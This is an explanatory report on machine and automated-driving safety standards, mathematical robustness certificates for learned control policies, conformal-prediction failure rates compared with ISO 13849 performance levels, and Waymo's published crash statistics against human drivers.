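ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. ISO revised both in 2025. The new edition adds cybersecurity requirements and includes rules for people and robots working close together, which used to be in a separate document. It also specifies more precisely how reliable each safety function must be, such as the one that stops the arm when somebody opens a gate.

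ISO 13849 expresses this reliability as a *performance level* from a to e. At level d, which is common for robots, a safety function must have less than one dangerous failure per million hours. At level e, the limit is one per ten million hours.

The EU Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this covers a network that stops learning before delivery. A policy that only moves a robot arm, while a conventional system handles safety, would not normally be a safety component.

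Two of the regulation's other requirements are relevant to wrong sensor readings. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines with self-evolving behaviour must stay within their defined task and movement space, the kind of property that can be proved with a reachable set.

### What the documents say about mathematical proofs

None of these rules requires a mathematical robustness certificate for approval. A separate standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023), explains how to produce one. According to its introduction, statistics can demonstrate that a network maintains its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires formal analysis.

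The standard covers proofs that a network's output stays the same and proofs about which states a system can reach. It warns that a guarantee for one test picture does not extend to other pictures, and that formal methods can be hard to apply to large networks. Guarantees for all inputs are easier to specify when each input has a physical meaning, as in a process plant.

| Document | Status in December 2026 | Role of a robustness certificate |
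|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition, with a revision in progress | Optional evidence about a known sensor limit |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 | Optional evidence in the safety case |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, 2024 | Optional evidence; refers to the first part of ISO/IEC 24029 |
| UN rules for automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Optional evidence in the safety case |
| ISO 10218 | Revised in 2025 | No specific role |
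| ISO 13849-1 | Fourth edition, 2023 | No specific role; cannot replace the failure-rate calculation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Due to apply from 20 January 2027 | Could support the limit on movement |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | First edition, 2023 | Explains how to obtain one |

ISO/IEC 24029-2 gives a method for proving robustness but sets no minimum level, so a manufacturer could follow it and prove robustness only to errors far smaller than those of the actual sensor. An assessor would have to judge whether the perturbation set is realistic. ISO/IEC has also drafted a third part on statistical measures of robustness.

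Safety engineers are familiar with proofs about ordinary software, but not with proofs about learned networks and the camera images they receive. A summary of a draft testing standard from ISO/IEC (2025) lists ISO 26262 and the general industrial standard IEC 61508 among the standards that recommend formal verification for safety-critical code.

### Where a proof would fit

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show that a car will stop before it reaches a stationary vehicle. A simplified safety case might contain these claims:

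| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In permitted conditions, the measured distance is at most 0.5 m too long | Sensor trials in each type of weather, calibration records |
| With an error of up to 0.5 m, the modelled car always stops in time | Closed-loop certificate |
| The real car brakes and responds like the model | Track tests |
| The car recognizes when conditions are no longer permitted, and responds safely | Tests with fog, glare, blocked sensors and false signals |
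| The car runs the same network that the proof covers | Release records and security checks |

The certificate supports only the second claim. The manufacturer would need further evidence about what happens when the distance error exceeds 0.5 m.

A certificate that small errors leave the action unchanged would support less, because the action itself can be unsafe, as on the flooded road.

One practical advantage of the proof over test results is that it specifies exactly what the manufacturer should measure. A sensor team can test whether an error stays below 0.5 m, but it can't test a claim as vague as "the policy is robust". But each retrained network needs a new proof. Waite and colleagues' proof for a single corner took 2.8 years of processor time, so a company that updates its software every few weeks would need much faster tools.

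### Eighteen misses per hour

Conformal prediction guarantees allow far higher failure rates than those used in machine safety. Suppose a bound on a robot's perception error may fail in 5% of ten-second runs. An hour contains 360 such runs, so the guarantee permits an average of 18 misses per hour. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a rate 18 million times lower.

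If every miss were dangerous, the bound's failure rate would have to be below one in 360 million runs. Ordinary conformal prediction would need about 360 million calibration runs to give a finite bound at that level. At ten seconds each, those runs would take a million hours, or 114 years of continuous operation.

A miss is not always a dangerous failure, however:

- The error may be in the safe direction. If the sensor places a person too close, the robot slows down unnecessarily.
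- The error may be only slightly above the bound. If the bound is 30 cm and the error is 31 cm, a robot with 10 cm of extra clearance still stops in time.
- A separate device, such as a laser scanner beside the robot, may stop it.

Suppose half of the misses are in the safe direction, and only one in 100 of the others uses up the extra clearance. The dangerous misses then fall from 18 to 0.09 per hour, or about one every 11 hours. That rate is still 90,000 times the limit for level d.

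Reducing this figure again because people are rarely near the robot would wrongly count exposure twice. Designers already consider how often people are exposed when they choose the required performance level.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of failure. The hourly limits in ISO 13849 apply to random hardware failures, while the standard controls design errors through requirements for the development process. A network can misjudge a clear picture even when its hardware works, so an engineer cannot simply enter its miss rate into the hardware failure calculation.

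Factories can avoid the difficulty by keeping the learned policy out of the safety function. A conventional scanner or gate switch stops the arm, whatever the policy does. This protects people even if the policy has no certificate, so companies probably have little reason to pay for one. It doesn't protect the product from damage, and it is much harder to use on a road, where the car has to drive close to people and stopping can itself be dangerous.

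### Waymo's crash record

For cars, the main alternative to a proof is a long driving record. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in m miles is e^(−rm). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below r requires this chance to be no more than 5%, so m must be at least 3.0/r. For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the US average for human drivers, this means about 275 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

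Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It does not report deaths as a separate category, because there are still too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its published analysis concentrates on injuries and airbags, which are more common. Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed journals:

1. Count the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA, leaving out those in which nothing touched the Waymo or it was legally parked.
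2. Calculate the human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways.
3. Give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most.
4. Raise the human injury rate, because drivers do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
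| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The correction in step 4 matters, but the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74% without it. The figure for serious injuries is less precise because it is based on about three crashes, compared with an expected 58.

An outside study supports the general conclusion. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68% lower than human drivers' rate. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*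 (2026) reports an 81% reduction for injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven few miles. The study was not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage. Other companies did not publish theirs, so the researchers could not calculate their crash rates.

Waymo's crash record is much stronger evidence about everyday safety than any certificate for a learned policy so far. It covers real sensors, real weather, other drivers' mistakes and every part of the software. But it becomes available only after the cars have driven the miles. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready, and treats the crash record as a later check on that process. The record also combines many software versions, so it may not apply fully to the latest one.

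### Rare conditions and tampering

An average over 271 million miles can hide a serious weakness in a rare condition. If blinding glare occurs on one mile in 100,000, Waymo would have driven about 2,700 miles in it. Even if none of those miles had an injury crash, the true injury crash rate in glare could be as high as 1.1 per thousand miles, almost 300 times the average for human drivers.

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities with no appreciable snow, so it excludes the closed freeway lanes behind two of the company's 2026 recalls. Most of the events behind those recalls would not have counted anyway, because they did not cause a crash. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also object to the limited range of roads, because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

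More driving gradually reduces the uncertainty about glare or snow, provided that the company records when they occur. Tampering is different because an attacker chooses the time and place, and can repeat a successful attack on every car with the same sensor, so the past frequency of attacks is a poor guide to the future. If nobody falsified a LiDAR signal during those 271 million miles, the record does not show how the cars would respond. A certificate could show this before the first attack, but only if its perturbation set included the false readings that the attacker could produce.
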